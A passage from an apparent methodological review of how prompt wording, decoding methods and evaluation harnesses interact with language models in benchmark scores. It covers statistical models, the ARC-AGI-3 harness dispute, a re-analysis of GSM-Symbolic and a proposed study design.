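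Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *CodeSense*, on harder reasoning about code. Their benchmark takes functions from real software projects and asks, for instance, what a function returns or how many times a loop runs. They tried five templates on a sample of the data and found that the best template depended on the model but not on the task, so they gave each of their 14 models one template for all the tasks. Because they ran this test to set up the benchmark, it is only weak evidence of how strongly template and model interact. If the pattern holds, a template that suits a model on one kind of code question will suit it on others, but won't show which template suits another model.

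The remaining evidence comes from tasks that need little or no reasoning. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) trained small models on datasets that mostly call for classification or a short answer. The datasets had an average of 6.3 prompt templates each. Two of the models, Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets and the same worst template on about 43%. Random picks would match about 16% of the time, or slightly more because some datasets have fewer templates. The overlap between the two models is therefore greater than chance, especially for the worst templates.

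Sadrieh also measured the interaction between templates and individual items. On average, 54% of the variation in a single item's score across templates came from how well a particular template suited that item, and on two datasets the share was over 70%. These gains and losses largely cancel when a template's effect is averaged over items, but they may not cancel equally in every model.

*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) found that prompt choice can greatly change how embedding models rank, though their task is not reasoning. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers for use in search or classification. The study tested six of them on 11 datasets with about 40 prompts each. When one model got its best prompts and the others got their worst, any of the six could come first, including the one that ranks last under the default prompts. This could happen even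 if each prompt helped or hurt every model equally, because the favored model got easier prompts than the others. The paper describes the result as an upper bound on what one party could do by controlling every prompt.

In their milder test, which is closer to what happens in practice, one model used its best prompts while the rest kept the defaults, and this moved bge-large from fifth place to third. Some models were also far more sensitive to wording than others. The typical variation across prompts was 2% to 6% of a model's score, but for the three BGE models it reached 30% to 45% on individual tasks. Since one model's scores swing much more than another's on the same task, some of the effect must be a true interaction between model and wording.

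*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models on summaries of 850 EU legal documents. This is also not a reasoning task, and the three prompts are not equivalent wordings, because each gives more detail about the summary than the last. Part of the prompt effect was shared across models, as the average score rose from 0.673 with the generic prompt to 0.681 with the benchmark's usual one and 0.694 with the most specific. The typical model's score differed by 0.034 between its best and worst prompts, while the best and worst models differed by 0.242.

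The rankings from any two of these prompts had an average Kendall's tau of 0.683, so about 17 of the 105 model pairs changed order on average. Individual models moved by up to seven places. The strong and weak groups stayed apart, and most of the movement was in the middle of the table, where scores are so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 can move a model several ranks. Even a small interaction between model and prompt was enough to reorder the models there.

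### Causes that experiments have isolated

To show what causes an interaction, an experiment has to change one thing and keep the rest of the model fixed. The clearest case is the *decoding method*, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text.

Most LLMs write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a response that is all blanks and fills them in over many steps, in an order that depends on how confident it is about each. The basic method fills one blank per step, and faster methods fill several at once. *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares the basic method with six faster ones on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, using six prompt templates for the grade-school math problems of GSM8K and two for the harder problems of MATH500. The table shows the accuracy of four methods under four of the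 templates.

| Decoding method | GSM8K, template 1, % | GSM8K, template 5, % | MATH500, template 7, % | MATH500, template 8, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blank per step | 77.33 | 74.98 | 37.60 | 34.00 |
| Fast-dLLM | 76.35 | 75.82 | 33.80 | 35.20 |
| AdaBlock-Fast | 76.65 | 75.21 | 34.20 | 36.20 |
| Elastic-Cache | 77.10 | 76.88 | 33.60 | 31.80 |

On MATH500, the basic method leads AdaBlock-Fast by 3.4 points (17 of 500 problems) under template 7 and trails it by 2.2 points (11 problems) under template 8. Someone who used only template 8 would conclude that AdaBlock-Fast makes the model both faster and more accurate. Across all the templates, the average Kendall's tau between two rankings of the methods was 0.539. Zhang and colleagues resampled the test problems and report that the choice of problems does not explain the disagreement. The model is the same in every comparison, so any difference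 in how it reacts to a template must come from the decoding method.

When two templates differed by a word or a character, the diffusion model's two outputs differed more if it filled two blanks at a time instead of one. The differences began early in the text and spread. Qwen3-8B, which writes from left to right, varied much less in accuracy than the diffusion model. But the two models differ in other ways, including their training, so this comparison doesn't isolate left-to-right writing as the reason.

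A second cause is the set of templates a model was trained on. Sadrieh trained copies of the two small models on one, two, three or more templates per dataset and kept everything else the same. Training on more templates generally raised both the average score and the score under the worst template, and it reduced the variation on individual items. Each extra template helped less as the number grew.

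Choosing a single good template worked much less well. Sadrieh trained each model on only the best-looking template for each dataset, and separately on only the worst-looking one. Both choices gave Qwen3-0.6B moderate gains and hurt Llama3.2-1B. Training Llama3.2-1B on the "worst" templates instead of the first in each collection lowered its score on new examples from the same datasets by 19.5 points. Sadrieh suspects that instability from training on one template caused part of this drop.

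Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tool loops isolate two more causes: how literally a model takes the answer-format clause, and whether the call format is the one it learned in training. Changing the clause or the call format often changed how regularly the same model called a tool.

The evidence about skill in code or a formal language is almost as direct. In Beiser and colleagues' tests, changing the notation but keeping the same solver helped DeepSeek-V3 and hurt the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The tests don't show why a model is better at one notation. The model may have seen more of that notation in training, but testing this would require training models on different amounts of each. Similarly, Codestral's large gain from code execution in Tong and colleagues' tests could come from its training in programming or from other differences between the models.

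### Causes that remain suggestions

Developers train chat models on text with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A model could therefore react badly to a prompt that lacks its markers or uses another model's. In Sadrieh's experiments, Qwen3-8B's scores differed by 8.4 points depending on whether it trained on the first or the third template, and it often broke the pattern that the other three models followed. Sadrieh suspects a related cause. Llama3.1-8B did not keep to the chat format until Sadrieh also trained its output layer, the last part of the network, which produces the word probabilities. Qwen3-8B already followed the format, so Sadrieh left that layer alone, and suspects that this difference in training explains the model's behavior. Sadrieh did not test the idea by training Qwen3-8B's output layer as well.

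Reinforcement learning is another plausible cause, though there is even less direct evidence for it. In this stage of training, a model writes many answers, and rewards for correct ones make similar answers more likely. If the software that gives the rewards can read only one answer format, the model might learn that format so thoroughly that it does worse when a prompt asks for another.

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers per problem, mostly in competition mathematics, from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and grouped answers with similar text. After reinforcement learning, the models produced fewer distinct solutions, both right and wrong. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model increased the variety of right solutions.

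That narrowing could make a model more or less sensitive to wording. A model with few ways of solving a problem may return to the same one however the question is phrased. Or it may depend on a prompt that leads it to that solution, and fail when the prompt doesn't. The experiment compares kinds of training, not wordings, so it can't show which happens. The reasoning models in Ku's study, whose law-exam scores barely changed across three instructions, fit the first account, but their near-perfect scores could also explain the stability.

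The evidence on model size is mixed. The smallest model in Hergert and colleagues' test made the most mistakes, but Llama-3.1-8B was within 0.01 points of the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models in accuracy, and a 32-billion-parameter model beat all three. The two large Llama models were the only pair whose mistakes overlapped strongly. They share a size, a developer and much of their design, any of which could explain the overlap.

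In Sadrieh's thesis, item-level variation was several times higher in the two small models than in the two large ones. The gap between the best and worst template was narrower in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one, but wider in the larger Qwen model. To save computation, Sadrieh trained all the weights of the small models but only a small set of added weights in the large ones, so these differences may come from size, training method or both.

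### One prompt for every model, or one for each

If different wordings suit different models, a tester has to decide whether to give them all the same one. A shared prompt keeps the instructions constant but can still favor one model, because whoever wrote it usually tried it on some model first and changed it until that model did well. The other models then answer a prompt tuned for a competitor. Laule and colleagues' planning problems raise the same doubt, because the top-scoring model generated most of them.

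A shared prompt can also leave out instructions that some models need and others don't. HELM, a public leaderboard, scores many models on the same benchmarks. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compares HELM's scores with those from prompts that software had improved. The baseline HELM prompts have no worked examples and no request to reason step by step. The six models compared include GPT-4o, which reasons at length mainly when a prompt leads it to, and o3-mini, which reasons before every answer whatever the prompt. The baseline prompts are therefore likely to favor o3-mini on problems that need several steps.

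The study tried five prompting methods on each model. One asked for step-by-step reasoning. Two others used automatic optimizers, which collect worked examples from training data, try candidate prompts on separate validation data and keep the best. Neither optimizer used the test questions, and HELM's software did all the scoring. Across all models and benchmarks combined, each of these three methods scored significantly higher than HELM's instruction.

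A gain pooled across models mostly reflects how much easier one prompt is than another on average, and that effect cancels when two models share a template. The gain shows that HELM's instruction understates what models can do, which matters to anyone who reads the scores as a measure of ability. It doesn't show by itself that the ranking is wrong, because that depends on whether some models gained more than others. Each score also comes from a single run at temperature 0, so a small difference for any one model could be noise.

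Tuning each model's prompt with an automatic optimizer answers one objection to tuning, that a tuned score depends on how much effort the developers put in. Suppose two identical models have scores that vary across plausible wordings along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. A team that tries 5 wordings on the first model and reports the best score can expect to score 3.5 points above the model's average. A team that tries 40 on the second can expect 6.5, so the second model looks 3 points better only because its developers wrote more prompts. An optimizer can give every model the same number of attempts, and choosing the prompt on separate data removes the part of the gain that comes from luck with the test questions. The remaining gain comes from the wording, though an optimizer may still be better at finding good prompts for some models than for others.

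Public leaderboards often don't control for this effort. The embedding benchmark that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen examined lets developers supply their own prompts, and for most of the models they tested, the reported score was above the middle of the range that other reasonable prompts gave. They compare this to *p-hacking*, in which researchers try many analyses and publish the one that works, but add that it needn't be deliberate, since a developer may just report the score from the prompt that did best during development.

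Tuning can also distort a comparison between pipelines. In He and Wang's tests, nearly all of GPT-4o's gain from using Prolog came from a single worked example. If a tester tunes the code prompt but not the plain-language prompt, the measured difference includes the effect of that tuning as well as the benefit of the solver. Tuning both pipelines equally would remove most of this bias.

Testing models with a shared prompt shows how they do when a user types an instruction that nobody adapted to them, and the comparison is only as fair as the choice of that instruction. Tuning the prompt for each model shows how well each can do after a certain amount of work, and the comparison is fair only if that amount is the same for all of them. Results from tuned prompts are more useful to a developer who plans to build a product on one model and refine its prompts for months.

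### The same models on two set-ups

A current dispute shows how much can depend on this choice, although wording is only a small part of the dispute. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the test, publishes scores from two *harnesses* (software that passes information between the model and the game). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form the tester can't read, and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

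The table shows the scores of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at different settings for how much it reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | Provider adapter, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |

More reasoning raised the score a lot on the standard harness but barely changed it with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points above its best score on the standard harness.

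OpenAI had already argued for such a set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder reports that Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test, where the software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a standardized approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

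A common harness stops developers from gaining an advantage through better engineering around the model, but it isn't neutral if it removes something that one model relies on more than another does. An adapter shows the model as a customer might use it, but part of the score then comes from the adapter.

The disagreement affects which of the best current models ranks first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's scores for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which are 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard set-up as 79%, which is 8.7 points ahead of Astra.

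ARC Prize's results table gives one score per model, 100% for GPT-6.2 (Astra) and 97.72% for Fable 5.2. Fable's score is so far above the 79% it gets on the standard harness that it almost certainly comes from an adapter as well. If so, Astra leads by 2.3 points when each model has its own adapter, whereas Fable leads on the standard harness. Switching from the standard harness to an adapter raises Astra's score by 29.7 points and Fable's by 18.7, and the 11-point difference is an interaction between model and set-up, like the one between model and template. Fable may lose less on the standard harness because it writes more useful notes for itself, but that is only a guess.

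The set-ups differ in what the model can remember, how the software shortens long conversations and which interface it uses, so none of this measures sensitivity to wording. Any of these differences could matter more than a phrase in the instructions. They are more like the difference between plain-language reasoning and a tool loop than the difference between two paraphrases.

Mixing scores from different set-ups produces the largest error. TNW reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. That comparison makes the newer model look 92 points better, but the difference is 55 points when both use the standard harness.

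## Telling a wording effect from chance: how many templates, items and models

Two models tested on the same set-up can still swap places by chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that, in a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Even a margin of error calculated from 500 items accounts only for chance in the choice of items, so a different wording could still reverse the result.

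### Where the variation comes from

Splitting a score into an average, a model part, a template part and their interaction works for accuracies. Single answers need more terms, because items differ in difficulty and the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. A *mixed-effects model* is a statistical model that includes all of these sources at once and estimates how much each one varies. For the answer of model m to item i under template t, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, it says

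y = μ + α(m) + β(t) + γ(m, t) + δ(i) + η(m, i) + ε.

The first four terms are the ones used for accuracies. δ(i) is how easy item i is for every model, and η(m, i) is how much easier it is for model m in particular. ε is everything else, including luck on a single run. Analysts often put the sum on a log-odds scale so that predicted probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

A mixed-effects model is "mixed" because it treats some terms as fixed and others as random. A fixed term describes the particular templates or models in the study. A random term treats them as a sample from a larger group, so the margin of error also has to cover the members that the study missed. The template is fixed if the claim is that model A beats model B when both read one exact text. If the claim is that A is better at calendar problems however people phrase them, the templates are a sample of possible phrasings, and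 a study that uses one template has a sample size of one.

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, makes this distinction for items. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

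Researchers disagree more about how to treat models. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and prompts as random but models as fixed, because testers usually pick models on purpose. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using LLMs to rate language learners, says that models should be treated as random if the conclusion is about competent LLMs in general. By that rule, a study concluding that code helps language models should treat models as random.

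Treating templates as a sample makes sense only if they all ask for the same thing. Messing requires them to share the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. In a test on MMLU, Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter and had many responses cut off at the length limit. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

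### What repeated runs can and can't do

A tester can average out random variation between templates only by testing more templates, and the same is true of items and models. Repeating a prompt averages out only the random variation between runs.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each, at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so reruns had little variation to average out. Even unlimited reruns would narrow a model's confidence interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the typical model. Treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 separate problems makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were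 too close to separate.

Reruns are still necessary in a wording study because they show how often answers change when the wording stays the same. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74. For a model that passes 70% of problems, this implies that two runs of the same prompt give different outcomes on about 11% of them (2 × 0.26 × 0.7 × 0.3). In CombEval, 14% of gpt-5.1's answers changed with the wording. Some of those changes could be this kind of noise, though the test used a temperature of 0, at which reruns vary less. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on sizing benchmarks, points out that a study with only one run per prompt can't measure this noise.

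### One template or ten

The next numbers are invented. Two models each get about 70% of 500 items right, and the model–template interaction has a standard deviation of 4 points. In other words, a new wording typically moves each model about 4 points away from where its own ability and the wording's general difficulty would put it. With T templates, N items, accuracy p and an interaction of standard deviation σ, the variance of the difference between the two accuracies is

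2σ²/T + 2p(1 − p)/N.

With one template, the interaction adds 2 × 4² = 32 squared percentage points to the variance of the lead. The items add 2 × 0.7 × 0.3/500 = 0.00084, or 8.4 squared percentage points. The standard error is the square root of the total, 40.4, which is 6.4 points. With ten templates, the interaction adds only 3.2, and the standard error falls to the square root of 11.6, or 3.4 points. A lead usually has to be about twice its standard error for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so a tester would need a lead of about 12 points with one template and about 7 with ten.

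| Standard error of the difference, points | 100 items | 500 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 template | 8.6 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| 5 templates | 7.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 templates | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 templates | 6.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

With one template and 500 items, the standard error is 6.4 points. Ten times as many items would lower it to 5.7, while ten times as many templates would lower it to 3.4. Most of the remaining error would be the 2.9 points of item noise, which more templates can't remove. *Ask Which, Not How Good* describes the same limit for judge models that favour particular systems, where only adding judges helps.

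The formula assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated, in which case they would disagree on 42% of items. Models tested on the same items usually disagree less often. If they disagreed on 20%, the standard errors would be 6.0 points with one template and 2.7 with ten, which is a good reason to give both models identical items.

An interaction of 4 points is plausible, but its size varies a lot between tests. With five wordings, a 4-point interaction would produce an average wording spread of about 13 points. For molecule questions, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a median spread of 17 points in the tool loop and 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's output.

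Messing estimated 3.5 points from 17 models run under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents working in a command line. Wording is only part of what changes between harnesses, as with the two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When the intervals also account for the choice of tasks and harness, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

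On MMLU, Messing found almost no effect of wording. Accuracy under four prompts ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. A tester with numbers like these should add items first. But those shares describe the uncertainty in an average score. When two models answer the same items, difficulty common to both models cancels out, so the interaction can matter much more to a comparison than its 2.7% share suggests.

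### How many models

Suppose a study finds that code raises the accuracy of every model it tests. If code made no difference, each model would be equally likely to gain or lose, and the probability that n independent models all gain or all lose would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ (a two-sided *sign test*). This is 0.5 for two models, 0.25 for three and 0.03 for six, and it takes at least six models to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. Agreement between two models is therefore little evidence of a general pattern, however many items each one answered.

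The calculation assumes independent models, but models from one developer share training data and methods. All six models in Tong and colleagues' main test gained from code execution, which gives 0.03. Two of the six are Gemini models and two come from Mistral, so counting each developer once leaves four independent results and raises the value to 0.125.

The sign test also doesn't use the size of the gains. Averaged by developer, the gains from execution ranged from 23.5 to 36.1 points. These gains are large relative to their variation, and a t-test on the four averages gives p of about 0.001. The benefit of execution is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence of which models were tested. With simulated code, four models gained slightly and two lost, and the sign test gives p = 0.69.

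### GSM-Symbolic and its re-analysis

Several of these problems affect one of the best-known claims about LLM reasoning. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K into question templates (not prompt templates) in which the names and numbers can vary. They generated 50 versions of each problem to make 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models with eight worked examples in the prompt. Scores on the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the distribution of scores on the new sets.

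Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate the steps they saw in training.

The variation between sets only weakly supports that, because chance would produce at least as much. If a model has a 0.8 probability of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 independent sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The observed gaps are narrower, probably because every set contains the same 100 patterns and so the same mix of easy and hard ones. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes a similar point. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 74% on the original problems and between about 69% and 81% on the new sets, which is well within the margin of error of a single score on 100 questions.

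The drop from the original problems to the new ones is harder to dismiss. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and tested each one's drop with a mixed-effects regression. The regression predicts the log-odds of a right answer from whether the question is an original or a new version. It gives each of the 100 patterns its own random intercept, because an original and its 50 versions share most of their difficulty. To get p-values, they resampled the 100 patterns 2,000 times and refitted the regression each time.

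Scores changed significantly for 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests at the 5% level. After correction for the number of tests, only phi-2's drop from 60.0% to 39.7% remained significant.

The other 19 models may also have been affected. Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points, which a test with only 100 original problems will often miss. A sign test on 19 falls out of 20 would give a tiny p-value, but the test assumes independent results, and the models all answered the same originals. If those originals happened to be easier than the new versions, almost every model would do worse on the new ones.

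Larger numbers seem to be part of the cause. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contain systematically larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had said was not a significant problem. When the statistical model allowed for number size, four of the eight significant drops were no longer significant. An ICLR blog post had already suggested this explanation, based on the one question template printed in the 2024 paper. The original problem has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it could never generate the original. Smaller ranges would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting that problem's three sums right from 82.1% to 86.6%, while Llama3-8B-Instruct would gain less than one percentage point.

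Długosz and colleagues then tested the eight models with four other prompt formats. They rewrote the solutions to the worked examples as simple text, as text under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution", and as Python functions in a simple and a structured version. For the two code formats, a computer ran the functions. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original problems to the new versions.

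| Model | Original prompt | Simple text | Structured text | Simple code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | **−20.3** | **−8.0** | **−17.0** | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | **−7.6** | −0.2 | −0.8 | **−4.4** | −2.9 |
| gemma-2b | **−7.0** | **−10.1** | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| gemma-2-9b | **−7.9** | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | **−6.9** | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
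| Llama-3-8B | **−7.6** | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
| gemma-7b-it | **−8.2** | +0.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | **−8.5** | −0.3 | −5.8 | +2.4 | −2.9 |
| Average | −9.2 | −4.0 | −3.2 | +0.4 | −1.3 |

(Bold marks changes with p below 0.05 before correction for the number of tests.)

Some of this shrinkage would happen anyway, because Długosz and colleagues tried the other formats only on models with a significant drop, and a drop that looks large partly through luck tends to be smaller when measured again. A change can also be nonzero without being significant, as with gemma-2-9b's 5.5-point loss with simple text.

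Phi-2's 20-point drop disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic. Its programs worked about as often on the new versions (66.6%) as on the originals (63.0%), so it could still work out which operations the changed problems needed. For Llama-3-8B, the prompt format mattered much more than the new numbers. Its accuracy on the original problems was 55% with the original prompt, 21% with simple text and 16% with structured text, and many of its answers to the text prompts were empty.

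The evidence favours critics of the claim that these models lack genuine reasoning. Average performance fell, but larger numbers and unreliable arithmetic explain a good part of the drop, and its size depends on the prompt. The evidence still supports a weaker version of the claim for gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, where the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that the models replicate patterns from training. Their tests covered only open models of up to 27 billion parameters, none of them recent.

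The re-analysis also leaves out the 2024 finding that scores dropped by up to 65% when a question contained an irrelevant clause. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* retested this on 2026 frontier models and found a much smaller effect after removing questions in which the added clause might change the answer.

### Many templates from few answers

Ten or a hundred templates need not cost ten or a hundred times as much as one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate a model's accuracy under every template from a small sample of answers. Their method, PromptEval, picks pairs of a template and an item at random, keeping the number of answers per template and per item roughly equal. It then fits

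Pr(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(t) − b(i)))),

where θ(t) is how well template t works and b(i) is how hard item i is. If θ is 1, the model has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. For each template, the software combines the answers it has with the fitted probabilities for the items that the template never reached. Versions that also predict θ from the template's text, such as whether it contains colons or dashes, did better.

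On three benchmarks, the method estimated the spread of scores over 100 or more templates with the compute needed to run two to four templates in full. Estimating the median took only about 200 answers, while estimating the scores of the best and worst templates took more. The formula assumes that a good template helps on every item, so it leaves out how well particular templates suit particular items, which Sadrieh measured. The method is therefore safer for estimating a model's typical accuracy than for predicting a particular answer.

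Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU under 100 templates. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first on the whole test under every template. But within a single one of MMLU's 57 subjects, most models' scores differed by about 10 points on average between the best and worst templates. A benchmark made of one kind of reasoning problem is more like a single subject than all of MMLU, so it needs more templates.

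Messing's later method runs a small pilot, estimates how much variation comes from each source, and then uses the remaining budget where it will help most. On MMLU, it added items until it had used all 200 available, then added prompts. This roughly halved the error compared with using one prompt. Running every item three times with one prompt was the worst plan, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's method.

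### A design for comparing pipelines

Comparing plain-language reasoning, code and solvers takes more templates than comparing two models, because the pipelines have to use different prompts and a template's general difficulty no longer cancels out. Suppose that difficulty has a standard deviation of 3 points across templates and the interaction again has 4. With 500 items, the difference between two pipelines' scores for the same model has a standard error of 7.6 points with one template per pipeline and 3.7 with ten.

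Comparing how much two models gain from code takes four scores, one for each model with and without code. General difficulty cancels again, but the four interaction terms and four sets of item noise give a standard error of 9.0 points with one template per pipeline and 4.8 with ten. A study with one prompt per pipeline can therefore show that execution adds 30 points, but not that one model gains 5 points more than another.

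The tester should therefore run every model on the same items in every pipeline and write several wordings for each pipeline before seeing any results. *FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha et al., 2025), a set of Finnish benchmarks, shows that this is practical. Three people, following shared guidelines, wrote five wordings per task for each of two prompt formats. If the problem description changes as well as the instructions, every pipeline should get each new description, so that any misreading it causes affects them all.

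A paper should report how many prompts the tester tried for each pipeline, and on which models and items. None of those items should appear in the final test. The same applies to worked examples. Every score should include every item, with missing answers counted as wrong in the main result and the number missing for each model and pipeline printed next to it. For any tool loop, the paper should also report how often the model called the tool under each wording. It should give results separately for each model, along with the estimated standard deviation of the interaction, because an average over models hides exceptions and reversals.

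A suitable design for testing a general claim about LLMs uses six models from six developers, three pipelines (plain language, code and a tool loop), ten wordings per pipeline and 500 items, which makes 6 × 3 × 10 × 500 = 90,000 responses. Simulated and executed code use the same response, so including both requires no extra responses. Running one wording per pipeline two more times measures rerun noise and adds 18,000 responses, for a total of 108,000. Running everything three times would take 270,000 responses and add little precision. A tool loop can need several model calls per response, so it will account for a larger share of the cost than of the responses.

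A much smaller design divides the 500 items among the ten wordings, with 50 items for each. Every model gets the same wording for the same item. This takes 6 × 3 × 500 = 9,000 responses, or 18,000 with one rerun, the same number as a study with a single wording. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the standard error of a difference between two models is still 3.4 points. However, a model's score on 50 items has a standard error of about 6.5 points, too large to show which wording caused trouble, and paired consistency cannot be calculated with only one wording per item. If even this design takes too many responses, it is better to test fewer models than fewer wordings, and to limit the claim to the models tested.
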